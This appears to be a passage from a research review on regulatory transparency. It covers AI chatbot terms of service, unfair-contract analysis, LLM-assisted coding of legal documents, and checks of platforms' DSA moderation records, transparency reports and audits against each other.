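None of the six companies described specific features of its service in the terms, and none gave any measure of quality, such as accuracy or uptime. All six promised 30 days' notice before changing the terms, but kept the right to change the service without notice. A company could therefore replace the underlying model without telling subscribers or changing the contract. All six also disclaimed responsibility for quality, and all but Google explicitly stated that they provide the service "as is".

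All six companies made the user solely responsible for both prompts and outputs, including when a third party complains. A user controls the prompt, but not the training data, the company's hidden instructions to the model or its filters. Breaking the rules can lead to suspension or termination, but no company explained which breaches lead to which penalty. Anthropic also listed degraded service as a penalty, without explaining what that involves.

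Pandit and colleagues contradict themselves on human involvement in closing accounts. Their text reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer human intervention in decisions to suspend or terminate, but one of their summary tables has a cross for all four. Their detailed results match the text, so four out of six is the better reading. The codebook may have caused the contradiction, because it covers both whether a human takes part in the decision and whether the user can request a human review in a single question.

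This matters legally because the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may cover the loss of an account, and Article 14 of the DSA requires the terms to describe human review. The team did not test the contracts against the DSA, but doing so is an obvious next step now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT under it.

Five of the six companies stated in their terms that they train models on users' inputs and outputs, including those of paying customers, unless the user opts out. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic still trains on a conversation if the user rates a reply with the thumbs up or down button. Only Microsoft mentioned using the content for advertising. DeepSeek was the only company to apply Chinese law alone, wherever the customer lives.

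### From wording to a verdict of unfairness

The findings so far describe the text of the contracts, and anyone with the archived copies can check them. Pandit and colleagues also argue that many of the clauses are potentially unfair under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, which defines a clause as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists examples of clauses that may be unfair, and the team matched three of them to the contracts: limiting consumers' rights when a service performs badly, changing a service without a valid reason, and letting the company alone decide whether the service conforms to the contract.

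On their project page, the AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use*, the researchers explain that "potentially unfair" is a legal category, and that an authority has to decide each case. A company would have some answers:

- Most of the disclaimers apply only as far as the law allows, so a company could argue that they take away nothing a consumer is owed. Pandit and colleagues reply that ordinary people can't know what the law allows and may give up rights they have.
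- A company may have a valid reason for changing a service, such as security. The researchers think the reason should count only if the change benefits the consumer. Whether it does is a question of fact that no contract can settle.
- The team did not examine help pages, adverts or the apps themselves, where a company may describe its service in detail. "Missing" in this study means missing from the contract.

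The argument is strongest against DeepSeek, which chose Chinese law for its contract with no exception for consumers' local rights. The researchers call that clause unfair outright. The rest is a well-argued case for an investigation. The contracts they studied are now more than a year old. Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI all changed some of their documents after the team finished on 20 November 2025, although a preliminary check suggested that the main problems remained.

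### The same clauses in 2023

Companies were already passing copyright risk to users in early 2023. Between January and March that year, Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (*Private ordering, generative AI and the 'platformisation paradigm'*, 2025) read the terms of 13 services, including ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and China's Ernie. All 13 made users liable if an output infringed copyright, and all but possibly one gave users ownership of the output. Edwards and colleagues argue that the companies were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like a website that hosts other people's posts, although their own models produce the content.

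Data protection terms changed faster than liability clauses. In early 2023, nine of the 13 services mentioned the GDPR in their privacy policies, and none explained much beyond the rights to access and erase data. By the end of the year, 12 had updated their policies and covered more rights, though nine still offered only an email address for complaints. OpenAI added an erasure form and a legal ground for processing straight after Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, which suggests regulators can get companies to change this wording. The liability clauses came under no such pressure and look much the same in the 2025 contracts.

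The comparison is loose because only ChatGPT and Google's chatbot, then called Bard, appear in both samples, and Edwards and colleagues call their results qualitative. They could not obtain the terms of Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, because the company treated them as a trade secret. Document analysis covers only what companies publish, and contracts between businesses are often private.

### Scoring explanations of ranking

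Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation*, tested how well six companies explained their ranking to businesses, which the Platform-to-Business Regulation requires them to do. Three were marketplaces (Amazon, Booking and Tripadvisor) and three were search engines (Bing, Google and Yahoo). The researchers collected each company's main page on ranking and the pages one click away. Yahoo had three short pages, while Google had 52 pages totalling about 87,000 words. Some of the marketplaces had not consistently put the explanation in their terms, where the regulation requires it.

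A lawyer on the team turned the regulation into a checklist of 17 questions for marketplaces and 19 for search engines. Some questions come from the regulation itself, such as whether the company lists the main parameters. Others come from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, such as whether the company explains its internal process for choosing those parameters, so a low score does not necessarily mean a breach. The team also dropped the word "all" from a question about whether the explanation covers all the main parameters, because no company states that its list is complete and the automated tools handled the wording poorly. The new wording worked better with the tools but made the question easier to pass.

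Three Belgian legal experts, one of whom wrote the checklist, scored every answer from 1 (not answered) to 5 (close to the legal standard). Bing averaged 3.5, Tripadvisor and Amazon 2.6 each, Google 2.1, Booking 1.7 and Yahoo 1.2. Yahoo's score is a poor measure of what its users could learn, because Yahoo relies on Bing's explanation and the team counted only Yahoo's own pages.

The researchers then recruited 134 people without legal training in the UK and Ireland and asked them to imagine they were businesses selling through Booking or Tripadvisor. The participants rated four statements about the explanations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table compares their average ratings with the experts' scores on the matching questions.

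| The explanation covers | Experts: Booking | Experts: Tripadvisor | Public: Booking | Public: Tripadvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How ranking works and its main parameters | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Why these parameters matter most | 1.7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| How to improve a ranking | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Paying for a better ranking | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The experts and the public agreed on which company did better, although on payment the public's preference for Tripadvisor was too small to be statistically significant. Sovrano and colleagues conclude that the two groups closely agree, but the groups differed on how good the explanations were. On payment, the experts gave Booking the lowest possible score, meaning that it had not answered the question at all, while the public gave it a middling 2.9. The different scales account for some of this gap, but people who don't know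 what the law requires are also badly placed to notice what a company has left out.

The differences between the companies were also much smaller among the public. On the three questions with a significant difference, the averages were only 0.23 to 0.35 points apart, while individual ratings typically varied by about a point around the average. That is a small effect by the usual conventions, although Sovrano and colleagues describe the differences as medium to large. Only 55 of the 134 people spent more than five minutes reading, and the gap between the companies was clearer among them. Participants only rated the explanations. A test of understanding would have asked them to use one, for instance to work out which of two hotels Booking would rank higher.

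### Having software do the reading

Paying lawyers to read documentation as long as Google's is expensive, so Sovrano and colleagues also tried to automate the scoring. In one method, ChatGPT scored chunks of the documentation against each question, and the program kept the highest score. In the other, a search tool found the most relevant passages, GPT-4 wrote an answer from them, and a formula rated how much the answer explained. The team converted all the scores to yes or no and compared them with the experts' majority view.

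ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 agreed with the experts on 63.9% of the questions, as did the method with the search tool. GPT-4 on its own agreed on 53.7%, slightly worse than random answers. The researchers called the results promising, but the best tools did less than four percentage points better than always answering "no". The researchers report that always answering "yes" would have agreed with the experts 39.8% of the time, so always answering "no" would have agreed 60.2% of the time. For Yahoo, all three tools scored 94.7%, the same as always answering "no".

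The ratings from the second method were more useful than its yes-or-no answers, since they tended to be lower where the experts were dissatisfied. Sovrano and colleagues recommended using the tools to find weak passages for a lawyer to review.

Those models date from mid-2023, and newer ones are much better at detecting whether a text contains a required item. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check which of the disclosures listed in Article 13 of the GDPR appeared in the privacy policies of ten popular apps, including TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu. The best set-up reached an F1 score, which combines a tool's sensitivity with the share of its findings that are right, of 94%, against 48% for an older specialised tool.

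The models did far worse when Aryal and colleagues asked them to find contradictions within a policy. Across four set-ups, the models flagged 120 contradictions, and the researchers confirmed only 18 distinct ones. Just three of the 18 appeared in more than one set-up, so any single run would have missed most of them. In one confirmed case, TikTok promised not to share data with third parties for a kind of targeted advertising, but elsewhere listed advertising among its reasons for sharing data with business partners.

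Models also struggle with passages that experts disagree about. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) compares a model's labels with expert labels for 3,726 passages from privacy policies. The model matched the experts on 81.3% of the passages where all three agreed, but matched the majority on only 57.7% of those where they disagreed. Regulators most need help with the disputed passages. Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem, because models can agree without any of them exercising legal judgement.

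When a model and a person disagree, however, the model may be right. In *Decoding the Legalese* (2026), a second person reviewed each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model. On one of the attributes checked, the model and the first person agreed on 80 of 100 statements, and the second person sided with the model on 15 of the other 20. The second person did not significantly prefer the human answers on any attribute. This blind review takes little work, and any team that uses a model as a coder could add it.

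Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, used GPT-4.1 to sort passages from platform policies into the 17 categories that platforms must use when they report moderation decisions to the European Commission. The model read 447 documents from 31 services, with some products, such as TikTok Shop, counted as separate services. The documents came from a database of terms that the Commission now maintains, so researchers don't have to archive the terms themselves.

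One of the researchers, who had no legal training, then labelled 75 of the passages by hand. Only 30% of the categories the model had assigned matched hers. Ranucci and colleagues can't tell whether the model or the researcher was wrong, or whether the categories overlap too much to apply consistently. They treat the model's counts as upper limits, so it is more informative when the model doesn't find a category than when it does. If a model that assigns categories too readily finds no rule on violence in Wikipedia's terms, there probably isn't one.

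Judging whether a clause is fair is harder than sorting it. *Text to Trust* (2025) describes testing language models on thousands of clauses that people had labelled fair or unfair, then analysing terms from thousands of websites. A model that does well on such a test reproduces the annotators' judgments, which may differ from a court's.

### Blank pages and unwritten rules

A company's documents show what it has promised, but not what its systems do or whether anyone has read them. Some evidence suggests that content moderation can differ widely from the written rules. Ranucci and colleagues cite research on one platform whose written terms accounted for only a fraction of the content it removed. Even coding those terms perfectly would have given a poor picture of what the platform removed.

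Sometimes the explanation is missing. Meta publishes "system cards", pages that explain how its ranking systems choose what to show. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, reproduces the card for Facebook's notifications, which should have listed the main parameters but appeared blank until an update on 24 March 2025. Fabbri cites it as an example of the gaps that the DSA's auditors overlooked.

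The image doesn't show how long the card was blank or whether every visitor saw it that way, since a page can fail to load in one browser and work in another. But a researcher who only counted system cards would have recorded this one as published. The updated page contains an explanation, so without a saved copy nobody could show that it had been missing.

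## Checking platforms' own reports on content moderation

A platform's terms describe what it may remove, and the DSA also makes platforms publish records of what they removed, in enough detail for researchers to count individual decisions. Platforms write these records themselves, and outsiders can't see the systems behind them. But several of the records should describe the same decisions, so outsiders can check them against each other.

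### One decision, three records

Suppose Instagram's software mistakes a holiday photo for nudity and removes it. Meta, which owns Instagram, must send the person who posted the photo a statement of reasons and file that statement in the Transparency Database "without undue delay". It must also count the removal in the transparency report that very large services publish twice a year.

| | Notice to the user | Database entry | Transparency report |
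|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | The user | Anyone | Anyone |
| What it covers | One decision | One decision | Usually six months of decisions |
| What it should contain | The restriction, the facts, the rule, any use of automation, how to appeal | The restriction, a category, the facts, the rule, any use of automation, and the dates of the post, the decision and the filing | Totals by category and by what prompted the decision, accuracy of automated tools, number of moderators |
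| What it leaves out | Other people's cases | The photo, the user, how to appeal | Individual decisions |

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the statement of reasons as the most developed existing record of its kind, one that a company must write for each decision and whose contents the law prescribes. The version in the database contains less information. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) compared the database's form with Article 17 and counted 33 fields about the decision. Platforms always had to complete eight of them, and only one of the eight, on the facts and circumstances, allowed free text. The form had no field for how to appeal, although Article 17 requires that information.

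The database shows that a platform recorded a decision, but no field records whether the platform sent the user the notice. The entry doesn't include the photo or a name, so the user can't look up the case and a researcher can't find the user and ask. Meta could file a perfect entry without telling the user anything, or file a bare one after sending a careful notice.

### The same sentence, hundreds of thousands of times

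Kaushal and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how vague the platforms' reasons were. They analysed 131 million entries that very large platforms filed between 19 and 28 November 2023, two months after the database opened. More than half came from Google Shopping, which used one standard paragraph for the facts in 99.5% of its entries. TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its entries: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." A user could learn from this who started the inquiry, but nothing about the video.

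Facebook and Instagram explained their moderation decisions with just two sentences, one for content and one for accounts, and both said only that the item violated the terms of use. When X had to name the law that a post had broken, its most common answer was "NsfwAdultContent", which looks like an internal software label. AliExpress gave more specific reasons, such as telling one seller that the brand name on a product listing was wrong, but it wrote most of its reasons in Chinese.

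Standard wording doesn't automatically break the rules, since a thousand people who post the same fraudulent link can properly receive the same explanation. But Instagram filed roughly 900,000 entries in those ten days, and two sentences aren't enough to explain to that many people what was wrong with their posts. Article 17 requires a "clear and specific" statement, and Kaushal and colleagues left open whether a generic one can ever qualify.

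They also found that 99.8% of the entries relied on the platform's own terms and only 0.2% on the law. Ranucci and colleagues treat the 99.8% as the share of entries in the database's catch-all category, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". But the database records the ground and the category in separate fields, so a platform can rely on its terms and still choose the category "violence". An analysis by the magazine *Der Spiegel* is a better guide to how often platforms use the catch-all. It found that Meta cited a general violation of its rules in 77.4% of its Instagram decisions in the last quarter of 2024.

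That figure appears in a complaint to Ireland's media regulator by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin civil rights organisation acting for an Instagram user in Dublin. GFF's *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited* includes one database entry for each of the 13 categories that Meta had used on Instagram. The categories ranged from self-harm to fraud to elections, but Meta gave the same explanation in every entry. It cited the section of its terms called "How You Can't Use Instagram", which lists every kind of banned conduct and refers to several further rulebooks.

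GFF used these entries as evidence of what users were told, but Meta could reply that users saw more in the app. GFF reads Article 24(5), which creates the database, as requiring platforms to submit the whole statement apart from personal data. On that reading, Meta either sent users notices as empty as the entries, which would break Article 17, or withheld part of fuller notices from the database. Meta's best defence would be that a specific explanation often contains personal data, such as a description of who is in a photo, but Meta could remove that data and still state which rule the photo broke.

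### Matching entries to rules

When a platform doesn't name the rule it applied, software could perhaps identify it if the platform's statement and rules are specific enough. Ranucci and colleagues describe an attempt by Eßer and Spanakis (2025), who linked TikTok's statements to the most relevant clauses in its terms, labelled 100 statements by hand, and concluded that the statements and the clauses were both often too broad. If a statement could refer to ten clauses, a language model can pick the most likely one, but it can't determine which one the moderator had in mind. It also can't determine whether the post broke the clause, because the database doesn't contain the post.

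Ranucci and colleagues (October 2026) matched policy passages, rather than individual entries, to the database's 17 categories. Their strongest finding is visible in the Commission's published list, so it doesn't depend on GPT-4.1's unreliable labels. The catch-all has its own subheadings for nudity, adult sexual material, age restrictions and banned goods, which overlap with specific categories such as the protection of minors and unsafe products. Every banned post also breaks the platform's terms, so the catch-all is never a false label. It would even be a reasonable choice for the holiday photo, because it has a subheading for nudity.

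Some of the vagueness may therefore come from the Commission's form. Fourteen of the 17 categories name a kind of harm, but many platform rules concern something else, such as who may open a seller's account. Ranucci and colleagues propose adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule, for example harm-based, commercial or procedural. The form doesn't explain all of the vagueness, though, because it already had an optional field for a link to the rule, and Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms left it empty 99.9% of the time.

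### Three checks on Instagram

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, tested the totals in Instagram's first four transparency reports for consistency, an idea they borrowed from financial auditing. They checked whether the figures within each report added up, whether the reports matched the database, and whether the figures made sense from one period to the next.

In Meta's first report, the listed categories add up to 4.9 million removals, but the total is 76.3 million. The other 71.4 million, or 94%, were "other violations", which Meta counted but didn't list. The total may be right, but readers can't tell what most of the removed content was. In the second report, Meta listed spam for the first time, with 29.6 million removals, and the unlisted remainder fell to 1.4 million. Sekwenz and colleagues count these gaps as a breach of the Commission's instructions,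 under which totals must equal the sum of the categories. Those instructions did not become binding until July 2025. The researchers also misstate the gap in the fourth report as 147,746, when the figures in their table give 92,702.

Total removals fell by 51%, then 67%, then 44% over successive reports, and Meta didn't explain why. Between the second and third reports, spam removals fell by 24.4 million, which was 98% of the total drop. All other removals fell by only 6%.

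The next drop looks different because removals other than spam halved. Part of the reason may be a shorter reporting period. The third report ended on 30 September 2024, and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) covers January to June 2025, which leaves only three months for the fourth report unless the periods overlap. Notices of illegal content also halved, from 322,283 to 163,760. Monthly rates would therefore be a better basis for comparing the reports than totals.

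Other changes are harder to explain. Between the second and third reports, removals for child nudity and physical abuse rose from 22,582 to 133,229, while automated removals in the same category fell from 7,832 to 5,927. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that Meta may have put more people on this work. It may also have moved another kind of content into the category.

Between the reports and the database, the researchers compared the number of accounts that Instagram had terminated.

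| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database minus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,506,546 | 109,919 | −9,396,627 |
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | −6,319,054 |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | −5,430,738 |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | +5,259,075 |

The first row means little, because the Commission opened the database only in late September 2023. In the third period, the database was missing 30% of the terminations that Meta reported. In the fourth period, it held 28% more terminations than Meta reported.

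For the third and fourth periods combined, the reports count 36.45 million terminations and the database 36.28 million, a difference of 0.5%. The totals would match this closely if Meta entered terminations from the third period during the fourth. The match could also be a coincidence, and the 6.3 million terminations missing from the second period never appeared later. Each entry has a decision date and a filing date, so a researcher could check for late filing by sorting the entries by decision date.

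The difference could also have innocent explanations. If the fourth report covers three months and the database count covers six, the database count would be larger. The labels also differ. Instagram's reports count "terminations", while its database entries use "account restriction", which also covers suspensions. Sekwenz and colleagues also noticed that one figure for business content combined Instagram and Facebook, and Meta acknowledged in its 2025 report that it could not always provide data for Instagram alone.

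### What changed with the 2025 templates

Standard templates were meant to end such problems. Since 1 July 2025, an EU regulation has prescribed the format, content and reporting periods of transparency reports, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission also adjusted the database's categories to match the templates. The first standardised reports cover the second half of 2025.

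In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested these reports for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. They also downloaded all 630.27 million entries the eight platforms filed in the same six months. Because the reports now share a machine-readable format, a program could do most of the comparison.

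None of the eight platforms followed the instructions completely. Some errors were trivial. Several platforms used the wrong country code for Greece, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Trujillo and colleagues recommend an automatic check on submission, which would catch mistakes like these. Other errors left readers without information. Platforms had to report the accuracy of their automated tools in each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat did explain that it doesn't generally track the language of a post.

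Platforms differed widely in how quickly they filed entries. LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day, almost as soon as they made their decisions, and YouTube typically took one day. TikTok filed nothing on 36 of the 184 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days. X filed nothing on 52 days, and its median delay was 30.9 days. In the first 56 days, X filed only a handful of entries, on four days. Anyone who downloaded the database that August would have seen so few entries from X that it appeared to have almost stopped restricting illegal content.

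The DSA doesn't define "undue delay", so no number of days marks a breach. It is hard to see what would justify a month, though, when other platforms took a day. These figures cover only the time from decision to filing, so they don't show how long users waited for their notices.

### The missing millions

Platforms take most moderation decisions on their own initiative, without a notice from outside. For each platform, Trujillo and colleagues counted the own-initiative actions based on its terms, both in the database and in the platform's report. The two counts should be the same.

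| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the report (millions) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.068 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.052 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.299 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.089 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.357 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.425 |
| X | none | 20.87 | – |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.186 |
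| YouTube, adverts | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.015 |

The last column measures how far apart the two counts are. The figures behave like the natural logarithm of one count divided by the other:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actions in the report}}{\text{actions in the database}}\right)$$

LinkedIn's figures confirm this. For actions that followed notices of illegal content, LinkedIn reported 484 and filed 24,570, and ln(484 / 24,570) is −3.927, the value that Trujillo and colleagues give. For own-initiative actions, ln(4.01 / 0.15) is about 3.29, against their 3.299, and rounding the counts to the nearest 10,000 explains the difference. The name also fits, because if someone mixed all the notice-based actions from LinkedIn's two records and drew one at random, the odds that it came from the report would be 484 to 24,570.

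On a logarithmic scale, differences by the same factor are the same size in either direction. The value is +0.69 if the report has twice as many actions as the database, −0.69 if it has half as many, and zero if the counts are equal. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the value gives the original ratio. LinkedIn's 3.299 means its report had 27 times as many own-initiative actions as the database, and YouTube's 5.186 means 179 times as many.

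However, a ratio doesn't show how many decisions are involved. TikTok's ratio was only 0.425, but it represents a gap of 89.5 million actions. YouTube's ratio was 4.431 for notices from trusted flaggers, the organisations that national regulators recognise as expert in illegal content, but the counts being compared were only 84 and 1.

In YouTube's two rows, the advert figures differ by 1.5%, while nearly all its decisions about users' own videos and comments are absent from the database. YouTube may have separate reporting systems for the two, with only the advert system properly connected to the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect something similar at X, where the report was detailed but the database entries were poor. They warn that outsiders can't establish the cause from the published data.

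X reported 20.87 million own-initiative actions under its terms but filed none of them in the database, where it has only ever filed entries for illegal content. Danny Mekić received no notice from X about a restriction on his account. If X restricted it under its own rules and followed its usual practice, the database would contain no record of that decision.

Platforms' reported counts of actions taken after legal notices can be higher or lower than the counts in the database. X reported 388,095 actions after notices under Article 16, the DSA's procedure for reporting illegal content, but the database has none under that heading. Snapchat reported 2,961 such actions but filed 1,755,538 in the database. It may have classed ordinary user complaints as legal notices there, while using a narrower definition in its report.

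Platforms even differ in how they separate illegal content from content that only breaks their own rules. LinkedIn and Pinterest said that when content breaks both the law and their rules, they record it as a rule violation. Snapchat was the only platform to use the database's field for such cases systematically, in 28.9% of them. The tiny share of entries based on the law therefore doesn't show how much illegal content platforms remove.

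### Whether a person or a machine decided

People appealing a moderation decision need to know whether automated tools were involved, because a classifier and a person make different mistakes. The two public records often disagree about whether such tools were used as well.

X marked nearly all its entries as involving no automation, although it had acted almost instantly after users posted the content. The volume doesn't rule out human moderators, since about 218,000 entries in six months is around 1,200 a day. The speed is much harder to explain, because someone has to see the post and report it, and a moderator then has to reach it in the queue. Trujillo and colleagues call X's account implausible. X also labelled almost all of these items as synthetic media, meaning AI-generated or manipulated content, and only a few dozen as text, which is odd for a site that consists largely of text.

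Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database entries as fully automated. Pinterest's report attributed very high levels of moderation to machines alone, although in 99% of its database entries a person had found the content and the decision was only partly automated. For YouTube's adverts, the number of actions is nearly the same in the report and the database, but the share involving automation differs. Trujillo and colleagues measured that difference with Cohen's *h*, which runs from 0 for identical shares to about 3.14 for the largest possible gap, and found 1.5. Shares of 100% and 54% would give about the same value.

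The accuracy figures also need careful reading. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate, but its recall, or sensitivity, was 0.15%. Both can be true because together they imply that about 1.1% of the items broke the rules, so a tool that never flagged anything would also be right about 98.9% of the time. For adverts, YouTube reported a recall of 99.96%. The large gap suggests that YouTube calculated the two recall figures differently, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether readers can compare them at all.

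### Google's complaint about guidance

Platforms can reasonably argue that the Commission hasn't told them clearly enough what to count. In YouTube's report, Google complained that it lacked precise guidance on calculating monthly users, the figure used to decide whether a service counts as very large. Google's complaint didn't cover statements of reasons, but the term "partially automated" used in them has no official definition either.

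Google reported 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, but Trujillo and colleagues reached only 28.5 million by adding the country's 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and 2 million monthly foreign tourists. Google itself stated that users should not generally exceed residents plus businesses, or 26.5 million. It attributed the excess to privacy protections that limit its ability to recognise one person on several devices, but the figures cover only people who had signed in.

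Anyone who wants to compare platforms needs these numbers. Pinterest filed about two entries per user in six months, while LinkedIn filed about one for every 300 users. The gap may come partly from how strictly each platform moderates, partly from missing entries and partly from miscounted users, and the published data aren't enough to separate these causes.

### What a mismatch can prove

When two counts that should match differ, at least one is wrong or they don't cover the same decisions. A company may have misfiled entries, used different dates, or counted a post with three violations three times, or two of its departments may have read the law differently. Only some of these are breaches of the DSA.

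The law exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content from the database, so a platform may legally count millions of spam removals in its report without filing any there. That could account for part of the shortfall at YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok. X would be fully compliant only if the exemptions covered all 20.87 million actions, which is hard to believe, though an outsider can't rule it out. The exemptions can't explain the opposite gap at Snapchat, where the database holds nearly 600 times as many notice-based actions as the report. Either at least one of those records is wrong, or the company used the same legal term in two senses.

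Agreement between the records is weaker evidence than it looks, because one company writes both and may draw them from the same log. If the log leaves out a kind of decision, such as quietly hiding an account from search, both records will omit it and still match. Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this. The entries can also be uninformative even when the totals match. Facebook and Instagram were among the most consistent platforms in the comparison, yet the sentences Kaushal and colleagues found in their entries in 2023 would hardly help a user write an appeal.

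As a third source, researchers could ask volunteers to share the moderation notices they receive, then look for the matching entries in the database. This wouldn't work for Facebook, which files about a million entries a day, because each notice would match thousands of near-identical ones. YouTube filed only about 900 a day on its own initiative about users' content. If a volunteer's removed video had no entry with the right dates and category, that would be good evidence that YouTube hadn't filed one. The notices would also show what users were told, which the database can't.

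The platforms' internal logs would settle most of the remaining questions. Tessa and colleagues (2025) proposed checking both public records against these logs, and Article 40 lets regulators demand such data. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission met the very large services and national regulators to discuss the inconsistencies between the two records. The Commission said the participants committed to publishing the most accurate data possible.

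## What independent auditors examine and conclude

Outside researchers can't see a platform's internal logs, but its auditors can. Article 37 of the DSA entitles them to all relevant data from the very large service they audit, including data about its algorithms. The service that pays for the audit also chooses the firm. EY, KPMG and Deloitte, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

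### How an audit works

The Commission's rules for these audits require the auditor to set criteria for each duty. The platform first gives the auditor its "benchmarks", meaning its own definitions of the law's vague terms. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Meta told EY that deciding a complaint on Facebook "without undue delay" means within 72 hours. An auditor can then draw a sample of complaints and count how many took longer. Meta also counted a user as posting illegal content "frequently" after seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel found this surprisingly lenient, a judgment nobody could have made without the audit report.

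Seventeen of the first 19 reports followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than financial accounts, as KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) notes. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, list the standard's five ways of gathering evidence, which come from financial auditing. For a switch that turns off profiling, they might look like this:

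- **Inspection:** reading the code, settings or policy behind the switch
- **Observation:** watching an employee test a new version of it
- **Inquiry:** interviewing the managers responsible
- **Confirmation:** asking a third party, such as a contractor, to back up what the company said
- **Re-performance:** repeating the company's own test independently

An auditor could do all five without ever using the app as a customer would.

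Auditors also choose whether to test a platform's internal controls, such as a rule that someone must approve each change to the feed, test the results directly, which they call substantive testing, or do both. If the controls are reliable, the auditor needs to check fewer results. In the first round, 79.5% of the procedures were substantive or mixed, and KPMG suggests that many controls were too new to rely on.

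For each duty, the auditor reaches a positive conclusion, a positive one with comments, or a negative one. An auditor without enough evidence issues a "disclaimer of opinion" instead of a conclusion. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform publishes a response.

### Feeds, minors and sensitive data

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three sets of rules that they thought an auditor couldn't check from documents alone. These were the rules on feed controls (Articles 27(3) and 38), the ban on showing minors adverts based on profiling (Article 28(2)), and the ban on targeting adverts through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions (Article 26(3)). The table shows how the auditors described their work.

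| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed controls | Changed the options and compared recommendations before and after | Checked that the control existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the audited period |
| No profiled adverts for minors | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without figures | Accepted the age that users state; Meta shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors | Gave no conclusion on the broader duty to protect minors, Article 28(1) |
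| No targeting by sensitive data | Checked that advertisers can choose only from an approved list | Relied on contracts that make the data controller responsible for campaign data | Tested that the system blocks adverts containing banned keywords |

None of the three tests for sensitive data would catch indirect targeting. An advertiser could reach people with a particular illness through a permitted list of interests, without using a banned word or category. Similarly, the age test counts a 13-year-old who enters a false birth date as an adult.

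EY's test of the YouTube feed was the most direct. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares the recommender audits, rates this test the most robust, and recommends it to other auditors. However, EY didn't report how much the recommendations changed. A feed changes with every refresh, so a before-and-after comparison needs a second account whose settings stay the same.

Solarova and colleagues also find it troubling that KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence and issued negative conclusions, while EY made confident claims with little support and issued positive ones. Four reports are little evidence of a pattern, and KPMG had other reasons for failing TikTok's controls. EY may also have recorded its accuracy figures in confidential annexes. The researchers describe their four reports as the complete set for major social media platforms, but X, LinkedIn, Pinterest and Snapchat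 had also published audit reports. Leaving out X matters most, because its auditor, FTI Consulting, was the most critical.

### The dispute over Article 27

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the "main parameters", which include the "most significant" criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. EY's report on Instagram defines the main parameters as the "top Predictive Events and their corresponding top Signals". A predictive event is a model's estimate of how likely the user is to take an action, such as liking a post. Signals are the raw inputs to that estimate, such as how long the user watched similar videos. Fabbri, in a study first published with Ludovico Boratto in 2025, found that the report defines the "most significant criteria" in the same words.

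The main parameters and the most significant criteria inevitably overlap somewhat, because the law makes the criteria part of the parameters. But if both have the same definition, a platform can satisfy it by listing its top signals without giving the reasons for their relative importance. Meta's system cards list 442 signals for ten recommender systems on Instagram. Fabbri found no explanation of how much weight each signal carries, and he concluded that if "relative importance" means weight, Instagram breaks Article 27(2). EY gave Instagram a positive conclusion on every paragraph of Articles 27 and 38. Fabbri also found that the relevant card didn't mention a setting in the app for the amount of political content.

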